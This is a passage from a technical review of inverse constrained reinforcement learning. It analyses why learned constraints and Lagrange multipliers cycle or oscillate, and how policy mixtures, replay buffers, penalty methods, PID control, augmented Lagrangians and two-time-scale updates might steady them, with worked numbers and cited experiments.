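A small change to the route example shows how training against past policies can fail. Suppose the constraint network is so limited that the costs it gives A and B can add up to at most 1. The budget is 0.3, C has zero cost, and the agent must commit to one route. Max-min gives A and B a cost of 0.5 each, which bans both. Training against an equal-weight mixture of past policies instead puts the whole cost on whichever of the two routes appears more often. With one A policy stored, that route is A, so the agent takes B. When the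 B policies outnumber the A policies, the whole cost moves to B, and the agent returns to A. The cycle is slower than before, but it never ends, even though the update uses every past policy.

The weights in the actual method aren't equal. Gaurav and colleagues noticed that agent data resembling the expert's slows the constraint update, because the update then tries to raise and lower the cost of the same behaviour. They therefore give more weight to whatever looks unlike the expert, using a normalizing flow. This is a neural network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through a chain of reversible steps, so that it can compute the probability density of any point. The weighting works as follows:

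1. Train the flow on the expert's state-action pairs, and record the mean $\mu_E$ and standard deviation $\sigma_E$ of $-\log p(s,a)$ over them. High values mean that a pair is unusual for the expert.
2. Flag any agent step whose value is above $\mu_E+\sigma_E$.
3. Weight each trajectory by its share of flagged steps, and each policy by the average weight of its trajectories.
4. Draw a new batch from the stored policies in proportion to their weights, then apply the trajectory weights again when averaging the cost.

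This scheme counts a policy's unlikeness to the expert twice, first in choosing trajectories and again in weighting them. If it flags 80% of an old policy's steps and 10% of the newest policy's, the old policy is eight times as likely to supply a trajectory and each of its trajectories counts eight times as much, which gives it 64 times the influence. This is sensible if the newest policy is nearly right. It is less sensible if that policy copies the expert for most of the trip and breaks the rule briefly, because the brief violation is then the main thing left to learn. The threshold is also rough, since it would flag about a sixth of the expert's own steps if the expert's values followed a bell curve.

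### The evidence from the ablation

On four small tasks, Gaurav and colleagues tested the full method, a mixture with equal weights, and a version that trains the constraint only against the latest policy. Two tasks are 7-by-7 grid worlds, and the other two are variants of CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole while staying out of a forbidden region or avoiding forbidden moves. The researchers plotted constraint error after each round.

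In Gridworld A, the version without a mixture did worse than the other two, and the paper describes it as prone to divergence and cycling. In CartPole (Move Right), where the cart only has to stay to the right of one point, all three versions converged quickly and reached similar final results. The equal-weight mixture converged more slowly than the full method in Gridworld B and CartPole (Mid), but results on CartPole (Mid) varied a lot, and the paper calls the gain from reweighting minor.

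The direct evidence that a mixture stops cycling comes mainly from one grid world. The comparison is fair because the equal-weight mixture and the latest-only version differ only in whether they keep past policies, and the result fits the theory. CartPole (Move Right) showed no difference, possibly because a task with a single boundary gives the agent few alternatives to rotate through. The ablation doesn't include the robot tasks. The method also trains a new policy from scratch in every round, which lets the agent jump from one route to another, as in the three-route example. A loop that makes short, small policy updates may cycle differently, and a mixture may help it less.

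### The no-regret version

Kim and colleagues arrive at the same idea from game theory. Their constraint player uses follow-the-regularized-leader, a standard algorithm that picks whatever would have done best over all earlier rounds, minus a penalty that discourages extreme choices:

$$c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big)-R(c).$$

$T$ is the episode length and $R$ is the penalty, which must be strongly convex (curved at least as much as some parabola). Every past policy enters the sum with equal weight.

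The guarantee follows in two steps. Let $c^\star$ be the true constraint and $\text{Reg}_N$ the constraint player's total regret after $N$ rounds, in units of cost. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(J(\pi_i,c^\star)-J(\pi_E,c^\star)\big)\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(J(\pi_i,c_i)-J(\pi_E,c_i)\big)+\text{Reg}_N\ \le\ \text{Reg}_N.$$

The first step follows from the definition of regret, since the true constraint can't have done better than the best fixed choice. The second holds because each policy was trained to have a cost no higher than the expert's under that round's constraint. Dividing by $N$ bounds the average true violation by the average regret. In the three-route example, an update that uses only the latest data always bans a route the agent isn't taking. This update scores nothing, while a fixed ban on A and B would score one point every round, so the update's regret grows without limit. With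 memory, the constraint player misses only twice, so its total regret is 2 and its average regret after 100 rounds is 0.02.

The expert doesn't have to be optimal for this to work, only safe. But the guarantee is for some round, not necessarily the last, and a loop can have perfect memory and still circle. In the two-lane game, the constraint player's update was $y_{t+1}=y_t+hx_{t+1}$. Starting from zero, these steps add up to $y=h\sum_s x_s$, which is exactly the value that maximizes

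$$\sum_s x_s\,y-\frac{y^2}{2h}.$$

The plain gradient step was already training against every past policy with equal weight, because it is follow-the-regularized-leader with a quadratic penalty, and it still produced the endless orbit.

Training against past policies preserves earlier bans, but it doesn't stop the overshoot between options that the expert also uses. In the three-route example, the expert never uses A or B, so the bans on them can accumulate. In the two-lane game, the expert uses both lanes, so their costs must become equal again. If the agent retrains fully each round, it takes whichever lane has the lower cost, so no single policy matches the expert's even split, although the mixture of policies does.

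Averaging over past rounds instead of summing them reduces the cycling somewhat, because each new round then changes the costs less. If the cost difference follows the running average of $x$ and the agent takes steps of 0.1, the swing falls to roughly a fifth of its starting size after 1,000 steps. It shrinks with the inverse fourth root of the number of steps, so halving it from there takes 16 times as many steps in total.

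### Several tasks at once

Kim and colleagues extend the game to several tasks that share one constraint. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is cooking or cleaning. In each round, they solve a separate constrained problem for each task, then update the shared constraint on data from all the tasks. They do this mainly to avoid banning everything that a single expert happened not to do. It should also reduce forgetting, since one task may draw the agent to A while another draws it to B, and a single batch then contains both.

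The guarantee extends to new tasks of the same kind, with extra terms for the limited number of training tasks. With enough training tasks, at least one round will, with high probability, produce a constraint that works on new tasks up to a margin $\epsilon$ per step. The number of training tasks needed grows as $(2T)^2/\epsilon^2$, where $T$ is the episode length. For episodes of 1,000 steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 400 million before a further logarithmic factor, so the guarantee can't explain why the method works with few tasks.

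In the experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze to reach different goals. It could walk through the walls, but doing so carried a penalty that the learner didn't know. A network trained on one task predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on data from all ten tasks recovered most of the maze.

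In the single-task experiments, repeated rounds made the learned constraint more accurate. For a speed limit on the same kind of robot, the error in the learned limit fell from 0.249 after one round to 0.006 after ten. For a position limit, it fell from 0.052 to less than 0.001. A method that estimates the constraint once, from a search for high-reward behaviour, had errors of 0.246 for the speed limit and 0.311 for the position limit. Each figure is an average over three seeds. The learned constraint had the same simple form as the true one, a straight-line threshold, so there was little for a network to forget.

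These experiments don't test the effect of memory by itself, and it isn't clear how much memory the practical algorithm has. The paper describes a network trained by regression to output 1 on the learner's data and −1 on the expert's, with 250 update steps per round. It doesn't specify whether the learner's data include earlier rounds. Each round's policy is also initialised by imitating the expert, which keeps it closer to the expert than a fresh policy would be and may itself reduce cycling.

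In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) write the same update explicitly as an average over all earlier rounds. They also prove that a single round is enough if the agent maximizes reward plus entropy and every step is solved exactly, which makes memory look unnecessary. In the three-route example, such an agent would take A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. The first batch then contains both forbidden routes, so the update can ban them together.

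This depends on exact solutions. Over a 1,000-step robot episode, total rewards can differ by far more than 1 or 2. An option whose total reward is 20 below the best appears about once in 500 million tries, so a batch of practical size would almost never include it. An agent trained with an entropy weight of zero, as in the settings of Anwar and colleagues, doesn't spread its choices across options in this way.

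The constraint that Qadri and colleagues recover covers every state from which failure is unavoidable, so it isn't quite the one the expert had in mind, either. For a car in a forest, it includes the trees themselves and any state where the car is too close to a tree and moving too fast to turn away. A car with better brakes would have a different set of such states, so the constraint doesn't transfer directly between vehicles.

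### Keeping trajectories instead of policies

A cheaper kind of memory is a replay buffer, which stores old trajectories and mixes them into later updates. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) observes that most iterative methods throw away each round's trajectories, and that this tends to make them forget forbidden regions they found early on. Its method treats the expert's data as known to be safe and the agent's as a mixture of safe and unsafe. Before storing a trajectory $\tau$ as evidence of a violation, it checks that

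$$(1-\delta)\,r(\tau)\ \ge\ r(\tau_D),$$

where $\tau_D$ is the demonstration from the same starting state and $\delta$ sets a safety margin. With $\delta=0.1$ and a demonstration worth 90, a trajectory must earn at least 100 to get into the buffer.

The filter addresses a real difficulty with old data. Adversarial imitation learning, which trains a discriminator to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's and uses its output as the agent's reward, also uses replay buffers, mainly to reduce the number of simulator steps. Old data introduce a bias there, because the discriminator is supposed to compare the expert with the current agent. They are less of a problem in constraint learning. If a trajectory earned more reward than the expert's and the expert declined it, that is evidence of a constraint no matter which policy produced the trajectory or when. A clumsy trajectory from a half-trained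 policy isn't evidence of a constraint, since the expert may have avoided it simply because its reward was low. The theoretical method of Gaurav and colleagues doesn't need a filter, because each stored policy is optimal in its round and so earns at least as much reward as the expert. This guarantee doesn't hold for partly trained policies.

A closely related paper, *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), tested this combination in three MuJoCo environments and reports a more accurate constraint and fewer violations than one baseline. It compares whole methods, so the results can't separate the effect of the memory from that of the new classifier. The next step it proposes is prioritized replay, which would draw the more useful memories more often.

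### What the memory costs

Storing past policies is hardly a problem, because the networks are small and Gaurav and colleagues keep at most ten of them. Simulation is the larger burden, because the stored policies have to be run again. As written, their algorithm draws 50 trajectories from the newest policy to compute its weight, and another 50 from the mixture. On Half-Cheetah, this adds 100,000 simulator steps per round to the 200,000 used to train the policy. A replay buffer avoids most of this extra simulation by reusing stored trajectories.

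Total running times differed modestly on Ant and Half-Cheetah. Their method took 6:25 (hours:minutes) on Ant and 9:32 on Half-Cheetah, against 6:48 and 7:28 for their runs of the Anwar method. It was much faster on Gridworld A, at 1:16 against 10:43. The implementations differ and the times depend on the load on the machines, so these figures are weak evidence of the mixture's own effect on running time, though they show that it needn't make training impractical.

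A mixture also dilutes the data from the current policy. With five stored policies and equal weights, each supplies about ten of the 50 trajectories. By the end of the 125 rounds used for the Anwar method, each would supply fewer than one on average, so the current policy would have little effect on the update. Long runs would need larger batches, or weights that favour some policies.

Later work hasn't settled on keeping old data. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* builds on the game of Kim and colleagues, but updates its constraint using only the current round's samples. It tests pooled data later, when training a safety filter on states labelled by the finished constraint. In a simple task where a point-like robot must get past a circular obstacle, a filter trained on samples from all earlier rounds collided in 2.2%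 of runs and reached the goal in 78.6%. A filter trained on fresh samples from a controller that ignores safety had no collisions and reached the goal in 80.6%. The paper suggests that the early constraints were inaccurate, so the pooled states differ from those the robot meets in use. This is only weak evidence against pooling, because the gap in success is well within the reported spread and the experiment tests the filter, not the constraint. But it points to the same weakness as the reward filter above, that early rounds contain a lot of data from policies trained against a bad constraint.

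## Why does the Lagrange multiplier oscillate, and what steadies it?

A policy mixture changes the data for the constraint update, but it leaves the policy update as it was. That update has its own source of oscillation, the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of experience, the standard rule is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,e_k\big),\qquad e_k=J(\pi_k,c)-\alpha,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $e_k$ is the excess cost. Unless it hits the floor at zero, the multiplier equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the sum of all past excesses. It therefore reflects the whole history of violations, which can be very different from how the policy is behaving now.

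### One overshoot in numbers

In the car example, suppose the right multiplier for speeding is 1 and $\eta=0.05$. Suppose also that in each round, the car's excess cost falls by 4 for every unit the multiplier is above 1, or rises by 4 for every unit it is below. The multiplier starts at 1, but the car starts 8 units over budget.

| Round | Price $\lambda$ | Excess cost $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
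| 3 | 1.90 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 0.99 | −8.0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 14 | 1.03 | 7.9 |

By round 3 the car is back on budget, but the accumulated violations have nearly doubled the multiplier, which does not return to 1 until round 7. By then the car is 8 units under budget. After 14 rounds the run is almost back where it started.

Solving for the best multiplier in every round would make the oscillation worse. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the multiplier's objective is linear when the policy is held fixed, so its exact solution is always at one end of the allowed range. The multiplier would be zero whenever the policy was under its limit and at its maximum whenever the policy was over. Adding a quadratic term to the objective makes the multiplier vary continuously with the size of the violation. In the simplest version, the multiplier equals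 the violation divided by a constant, so it is zero when the policy is exactly at the limit. The policy has to stay slightly over the limit to keep the multiplier positive, which is why most remedies still keep a running sum of violations.

### Why a changing cost function makes it worse

In ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, the cost function stays fixed while the multiplier converges. In ICRL, the measured constraint violation tends to jump after each constraint update, even though the policy hasn't changed. Suppose the car drives at 150 km/h under a network that allows it, and the next update forbids it. The multiplier then starts penalizing violations before the policy can adapt.

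The multiplier may also get very little time to recover. When Gaurav and colleagues ran the Anwar method on the robots, each batch of policy training took 4,000 of the 10,000 simulator steps in a round. If the multiplier moves once per batch, it gets two or three updates before the cost function changes again. At the speed of the example above, the cost function would change five or six times within one cycle. (Those runs also list a budget of zero, with which the multiplier can only climb, a different failure from oscillating.)

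A bigger problem is that the overshoot affects the constraint network's training data. When the speed limit is known, too high a multiplier wastes some training time by making the car drive too slowly. In ICRL, that slow driving is also used as the agent's behaviour in the next constraint update. If the expert drives at 100 and the overcautious agent at 40, the update raises the cost of driving at 40, even though that is legal, and provides no new information about driving at 150. An error in the multiplier can thus become an error in the learned constraint and remain after the multiplier has recovered.

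In the appendix to their benchmark, Liu and colleagues warn that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, so a learned constraint may match the true one and still produce a policy unlike the expert's, with large variation during training. They considered replacing the multiplier with constrained policy optimization, which restricts each policy step directly, but say that ICRL might then not finish in a reasonable time. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the OmniSafe software library's documentation, adds that a large starting value or learning rate can lead to low reward, while smaller ones can lead to constraint violations.

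Such sensitivity may explain why Gaurav and colleagues' method matched the expert less well than the Anwar method on Half-Cheetah, despite its better constraint. They suggest that a better procedure for constrained reinforcement learning could close the gap, which implies that the policy update caused it. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't rerun the experiment with another procedure.

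### A multiplier inside the constraint update

The clearest demonstration of an oscillating multiplier in ICRL comes from the other half of the loop. The constraint update of Gaurav and colleagues is itself a constrained problem, with a budget on the expert's cost, and they tried solving it with a multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_c\;\;J(\pi_{\text{mix}},c)-\lambda\big(J(\pi_E,c)-\alpha\big).$$

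This $\lambda$ sets the penalty on the *expert's* cost. The procedure alternates between a step on the constraint network and a step on $\lambda$. If the network assigns too high a cost to the expert's behaviour, $\lambda$ rises until the network lowers that cost again.

When they ran this on Gridworld A, the multiplier oscillated. The share of expert demonstrations that satisfied the current learned constraint was high at first and then fell, which didn't happen with their usual method. The recovered constraint was noisy but still reasonable, and they conclude that the multiplier approach is correct in principle.

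A small calculation suggests that the constraint could survive the oscillation in cells that only the agent enters. Suppose the agent spends 60% of its time in some cell and the expert spends 30%. Raising the cost of that cell by one unit gains 0.6 and incurs a penalty of $0.3\lambda$, so the update raises the cost when the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 2 and lowers it when $\lambda$ is above 2. Each time $\lambda$ crosses 2, the update switches between making the cell more forbidden and making it more allowed. If only the agent enters a cell, there is no penalty, so the update raises the cell's cost whatever $\lambda$ is. The oscillation would then mostly affect the cells that both use, which determine whether the expert's demonstrations satisfy the constraint.

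The experiment is limited to one grid world, though, and the plot of the multiplier shows a single seed. The picture of the recovered constraint averages five seeds, which may make it look better than the individual runs, because oscillations at different points in their cycles partly cancel out. The experiment also isn't evidence about the multiplier in the policy update, where the problem is different and the gradients are much noisier.

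### The penalty method

Gaurav and colleagues avoid the multiplier by using a fixed weight. For a general problem of minimizing $f(y)$ subject to $g(y)\le0$, their penalty method alternates between two steps:

1. **Feasibility projection:** ignore $f$ and move $y$ in the direction that reduces $g$ fastest, until $g(y)\le 0$.
2. **Soft loss:** take gradient steps on $f(y)+w\max(0,g(y))$, where the weight $w$ never changes.

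The penalty is zero inside the permitted region and has a constant weight outside it. Because the weight doesn't build up during a violation, the penalty stops pushing on $y$ as soon as $y$ returns to the permitted region. The solution may still zigzag across the boundary, but only by about the size of a gradient step, and the zigzag doesn't grow into a long cycle.

The constraint update uses only the soft loss, with $w=15$:

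$$\min_c\;-J(\pi_{\text{mix}},c)+15\max\big(0,\;J(\pi_E,c)-\alpha\big).$$

The weight $w$ has to be large enough for the penalty to exceed the gain from raising the cost. In the shared cell above, that gain is 0.6, and the penalty once the expert is over budget is $0.3w$. With $w=1.5$ the penalty is 0.45, so the update would keep raising the cost of a cell that the expert uses, whereas with $w=15$ the penalty is 4.5 and the update reverses. Gaurav and colleagues tried 1.5, 15 and 150, found 1.5 insufficient, and settled on 15.

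The policy update does the opposite, setting $w$ to zero and relying on the projection. Each round of training first pushes the policy's expected cost down if it is over budget, then takes an ordinary PPO step that ignores cost. The PPO loss omits the penalty because the penalty's gradient would interfere with learning. The PPO step can push the policy back over budget, so the constraint holds only approximately. The supporting plots show reward and violations during expert training, for one seed per environment. Those runs use the true constraint, so they don't show how well the projection works when the cost function keeps changing.

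The penalty method's best-known results also don't show whether it steadies the policy on a robot. For Ant and Half-Cheetah, Gaurav and colleagues replaced their policy update with PPO-Lagrange, an optimized implementation of PPO with a multiplier, to save training time. They did the same for a lane-changing task built from recorded highway traffic. The accurate constraints they report for the two robots therefore come from a penalty in the constraint update and a multiplier in the policy update. This shows that constraints can be learned accurately with a multiplier in the policy update, at least when each round trains a new policy for 50 epochs.

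### PID control

Another option is to keep the multiplier and make it react sooner. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the problem as one of control engineering, like keeping a room at a set temperature. The standard multiplier rule corresponds to integral control, which responds to accumulated error. They add a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its trend:

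$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,d_k\big).$$

The three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are settings the user picks, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. Measure the excess cost $e_k$.
2. Update the running sum, $I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+e_k)$. The floor at zero means that a long safe stretch can't build up credit for later violations.
3. Compute the rise in cost since the last update, $d_k=\max(0,\,J(\pi_k,c)-J(\pi_{k-1},c))$. It is zero when cost is falling, so it can only raise the price.
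4. Add the three terms to get the new multiplier.

The proportional term damps the oscillation. In the car example, if the integral gain stays at 0.05 and a proportional gain of 0.1 is added, the multiplier jumps to 2.2 after the first round, because the car is far over budget, and falls as soon as the car slows. The car goes at most 3.1 units under budget, compared with 8.0 under integral control alone, and by round 14 it is 0.2 units over budget instead of 7.9.

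Stooke and colleagues reported that PID set a new state of the art on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hand-written costs, and was less sensitive to settings. Later groups had less success. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and a standard multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average safety cost was 13.72 with PID and 16.65 without, at the same average reward. But PID did worse in the highest-cost episodes, with a 99th-percentile cost of 83 against 64.

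Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic comparison in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers, using ten seeds for each, to map how reward and cost depend on the multiplier. They then compared the best fixed value with the standard update and with PID.

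Spoor and colleagues found that the best fixed multiplier differed from task to task, and that reward fell when the multiplier was set higher. The standard update oscillated during training, but its final results matched those of the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and were better on the other two. They attribute the improvement to the very different path that training takes when the multiplier changes. PID updates reduced the oscillation but needed careful tuning and didn't consistently perform better. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains.

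Their test of PID is limited, however. They set $K_D$ to zero, which removed the derivative term. They also set $K_P$ and $K_I$ to 0.0001, while the standard update had a step size of 0.035. Going by the formulas, the running sum changed the multiplier 350 times more slowly under PID, and that alone could explain some of the extra smoothness.

An expanded version of the study covers eight tasks with two cost limits each, in 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps. Neither automatic update reliably stayed under a limit of 25. One averaged a cost of 27.75 on Ant and 22.64 on Walker, while the other averaged 18.60 on Ant and 29.82 on Walker. On one of the navigation tasks, no method met the limit on average, including the fixed multiplier. Results varied so much between seeds that a method with an average under the limit could still produce runs that exceeded it.

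This evidence comes from known costs, and there are reasons to doubt that it carries over to learned ones. Spoor and colleagues ask whether steadiness during training matters much, since a user can save and deploy the best policy found during the run. But an ICRL user doesn't have the true constraint needed to identify that policy. Every intermediate policy also supplies data for the constraint update, so a period of bad policies does damage even if the run later recovers.

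The derivative term responds to changes in the constraint network as well as changes in the policy. If a constraint update raises the measured cost of an unchanged policy from 10 to 18, the term registers a rise of 8 and increases the multiplier. Recomputing the previous policy's cost under the new network could avoid this, because the difference would then reflect only the change in policy. The running sum has a similar problem, since it includes violations of constraints that no longer apply.

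Another of Stooke and colleagues' ideas may suit ICRL better. They rescale the policy gradient so that the size of the cost units doesn't matter:

$$(1-u)\,\nabla J(\pi)-u\,b\,\nabla J(\pi,c),\qquad u=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The factor $b$ scales the cost gradient to match the reward gradient, so the two have equal weight at $\lambda=1$. If the constraint network doubled all its costs, $b$ would halve, and the policy step would stay the same at a given $\lambda$. The multiplier would still react to the larger measured excess, so the scaling removes only part of the disturbance.

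Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID still oscillates because it reacts late and depends heavily on its settings. They instead use active disturbance rejection control, which estimates everything the controller's model leaves out as a single disturbance and compensates for it. They report up to 74% fewer violations, again with known costs. A changing constraint network is arguably such a disturbance, but it changes in response to the policy, which makes it harder to cancel than an outside influence.

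### Augmented Lagrangians and multiplier networks

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective. When the constraint is active, the policy minimizes

$$-J(\pi)+\lambda e+\frac{\rho}{2}e^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the penalty factor. The gradient of the two cost terms is $(\lambda+\rho e)$ times the gradient of $e$, so the policy responds to a price of $\lambda+\rho e$. That is a proportional term under another name. In the car example, a penalty factor of 0.1 with a multiplier step of 0.05 gives exactly the same numbers as the proportional gain did.

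The classical version also uses the penalty factor $\rho$ as the multiplier's step size. Once the policy has fully solved its problem, leaving a constraint excess of $e$, the update sets the new $\lambda$ to the old $\lambda+\rho e$. This is the weight on the constraint that the policy was just optimized under, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind the policy. The remaining excess is the change in $\lambda$ divided by $\rho$, so a larger $\rho$ means a smaller violation for the same change in $\lambda$.

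*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* applies this to problems with a separate constraint at every state. A single multiplier would penalize a robot equally in an empty corridor and beside a cliff, so a neural network gives each state $x$ its own multiplier $\lambda(x)$. Training this network with ordinary gradient steps adds two problems. Raising the multiplier at a dangerous state can also raise it at safe states nearby, and once the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, updates elsewhere can erase that state's penalty. A constraint network can forget in the same way, but here the forgetting occurs even though the costs are known.

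The proposed method, called ALaM, trains the policy with the quadratic penalty and updates the multiplier network every 200 policy steps:

1. For a batch of states, estimate $F(x)$, the expected discounted future cost from state $x$.
2. Compute a target for each state, $\max(0,\,\lambda(x)+\rho F(x))$.
3. Take five small gradient steps to fit the network to these targets by ordinary regression.
4. Compute the root-mean-square violation over the batch, and if it is above $1/\rho$, multiply $\rho$ by 1.01, up to a maximum of 5.

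The regression matters because its target specifies the multiplier that each state should end up with. Without a target, a gradient step on the network's weights changes the multipliers by amounts that depend on the network's shape and can be far from what was intended.

The ALaM experiments used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, ranging from a point robot avoiding obstacles to an Ant with a speed limit. Each run lasted 4 million steps, with five seeds. The experiments compared ALaM with seven other methods. Four of these used the same underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, and differed in how they handled the constraint: a standard multiplier, a multiplier network trained by gradient steps, PID, and an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier.

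ALaM had the best balance of reward and cost, and its results varied less. PID and the single-multiplier augmented Lagrangian oscillated less than the two standard approaches but often had lower reward. In an ablation, the researchers kept the quadratic penalty but went back to training the multiplier network by gradient steps instead of regression, and the oscillations increased. This suggests that the quadratic penalty isn't enough by itself when the multiplier is a network.

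*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports a similar benefit for policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise. It attributes repeated sampling of high-reward, high-risk behaviour to oscillating multipliers. Policies trained with its augmented Lagrangian met the safety limits on every task tested. Here too, the costs are given in advance.

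The convergence proof for ALaM shows why the method should settle, and also where a learned cost would break the argument. If $\hat\lambda$ is any optimal multiplier function, each exact round satisfies

$$\|\lambda_{k+1}-\hat\lambda\|^2\;\le\;\|\lambda_k-\hat\lambda\|^2-\|\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_k\|^2.$$

Every change in the multiplier therefore brings it closer to the solution, whereas plain alternating updates can circle the solution at a roughly constant distance. The proof assumes that each round finds the best policy exactly, that the network can represent any multiplier function, and that reward is concave and future cost convex in the policy. Neural-network policies generally violate the last assumption. In ICRL, $\hat\lambda$ would also move after every constraint update. The multiplier might get closer to the old solution in one round but be further from the new one in the next, so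 the inequalities from successive rounds no longer show that the distance keeps shrinking.

Combining ALaM with a constraint network could cause two problems. First, ALaM's penalty factor can never decrease. Each constraint update that makes the current policy look unsafe could raise it, so it might reach its maximum during the early rounds, when the learned constraint is least reliable. Second, a multiplier for every state would overlap in function with the constraint network, because the policy responds to the product $\lambda(x)\,c(x,a)$. A large multiplier can therefore compensate for a cost that is too low at a dangerous state. The policy would then behave correctly while the learned constraint stayed wrong, and because its behaviour would match the expert's, the next constraint update would do little to correct the error.

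## How fast should the constraint network change, and do gradient penalties help?

Every update to the constraint network changes the cost function that the policy and the multiplier are optimized against, so an obvious remedy is to make each update smaller. If the cost function barely changes between rounds, the policy stays close to its best response, and the next constraint update is computed from the data that its derivation assumes.

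### Why slowness needs help from the policy

Slowing the constraint down isn't enough by itself to stop the cycling. In the undamped $xy$ game, a constraint player that moves 100 times more slowly than the agent still circles, though each lap takes ten times as long. The agent has no stable best response, because at any nonzero cost difference it keeps moving towards the lower-cost lane.

An entropy bonus changes this by pulling the agent towards an even split. Near the solution, the agent then minimizes

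$$xy+\frac{\mu}{2}x^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the pull. For a fixed cost difference $y$, the best response is now a single point, $x=-y/\mu$. If the constraint moves at a fraction $\rho$ of the agent's speed, and slowly enough for the agent to stay at that point, then $y$ changes at a rate of $\rho x=-\rho y/\mu$. The cost difference shrinks steadily towards zero and never overshoots.

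For small steps, the constraint changes slowly enough to avoid overshoot when $\rho\le\mu^2/4$. In the two-lane example, an entropy weight of 0.01 gives $\mu=0.04$, so the constraint would have to move 2,500 times more slowly than the agent. A somewhat faster constraint still converges, but it spirals in. With an entropy weight of zero, which Anwar and colleagues list, no speed avoids overshoot.

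The general theory of two-time-scale updates gives the policy step sizes $a_k$ and the constraint step sizes $b_k$, and usually requires

$$\sum_k a_k=\sum_k b_k=\infty,\qquad \sum_k (a_k^2+b_k^2)<\infty,\qquad \frac{b_k}{a_k}\to 0.$$

The infinite sums let both learners move as far as necessary. The finite sum of squares makes the sampling noise die out. The last condition makes the constraint ever slower relative to the policy, so the cost is almost fixed while the policy learns, and the policy has almost converged whenever the constraint updates. For example, $a_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $b_k=1/k$ meet these conditions, and by round 1,000 the constraint moves at about a sixteenth of the policy's speed. The theory also requires the policy's best response to be unique and to change smoothly with the constraint.

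### What the tabular convergence proof assumes

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, applies this theory to ICRL. The cost function is a weighted sum of features, $c(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$. A feature might be 1 in one cell of a grid and 0 elsewhere. The weights $w$ also serve as the multiplier, so there are only two learners. The policy maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus minus cost, and the constraint update raises the weight of any feature the agent encounters more often than the expert.

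The argument has three parts:

1. With the weights fixed and a finite set of actions, repeated policy improvement reaches the best policy.
2. With the policy fixed, the objective is linear in the weights. The maximum over all policies is therefore convex, and gradient descent on the weights can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. (The printed proof calls this maximum concave, apparently a slip, since the conclusion is right.)
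3. If the policy updates run on a faster time scale than the weight updates, the pair converges.

The third part contains the assumption about speed, but the theorem states no conditions on the step sizes and cites a textbook chapter for the proof. The setting suits the theory, because the entropy bonus makes the best response a smooth function of the weights. But the proof covers only tables and fixed features. In the robot experiments, a neural network learns the features along with the weights, so the problem is no longer convex.

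The step sizes in those experiments don't follow the theory either. On Ant and Half-Cheetah, the feature network's learning rate is ten times the policy's, and the rate for the weights is about three times the policy's. The timescale separation comes from the amount of training, since the policy gets 200,000 simulator steps per round. The feature network's rate also falls by 10% each round, so its rates over all rounds add up to only ten times the first one. The features could therefore stop changing while the constraint is still wrong.

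Their tests of the entropy weight, with ten seeds per setting, suggest that the useful range can be narrow. On Swimmer, the share of time steps in violation was 0.33 at a weight of 0.00001, 0.002 at 0.0001 and 0.12 at 0.001. On Half-Cheetah, the reward was highest at 0.0001 and fell by about 40% at 0.01. The weight affects exploration and policy quality as well as damping, so these results don't isolate its effect on cycling.

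### What counts as slow in practice

The learning rate alone is a poor measure of how fast the constraint network changes, because methods also differ in how many steps each network takes. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth) uses one constraint step for every 5,000 policy steps. Kim and colleagues take 250 constraint steps in a row, at a learning rate 167 times the policy's.

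| Method and task | Policy rate | Constraint rate | Simulator steps per round | Constraint steps per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues, Half-Cheetah | 0.0003 | 0.01 | not listed | up to 10 |
| Baert and colleagues, Half-Cheetah | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 200,000 | not listed |
| Hugessen and colleagues, Half-Cheetah | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Kim and colleagues, Ant with a speed limit | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 200,000 | 250 |

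Only the third row has a constraint that is slow in every respect by the theory's standard. The method in the last row is closer to solving each problem in turn. The policy trains for a long time, so the batch is fairly accurate when the constraint update starts, but the constraint network can then change a lot before the policy trains again.

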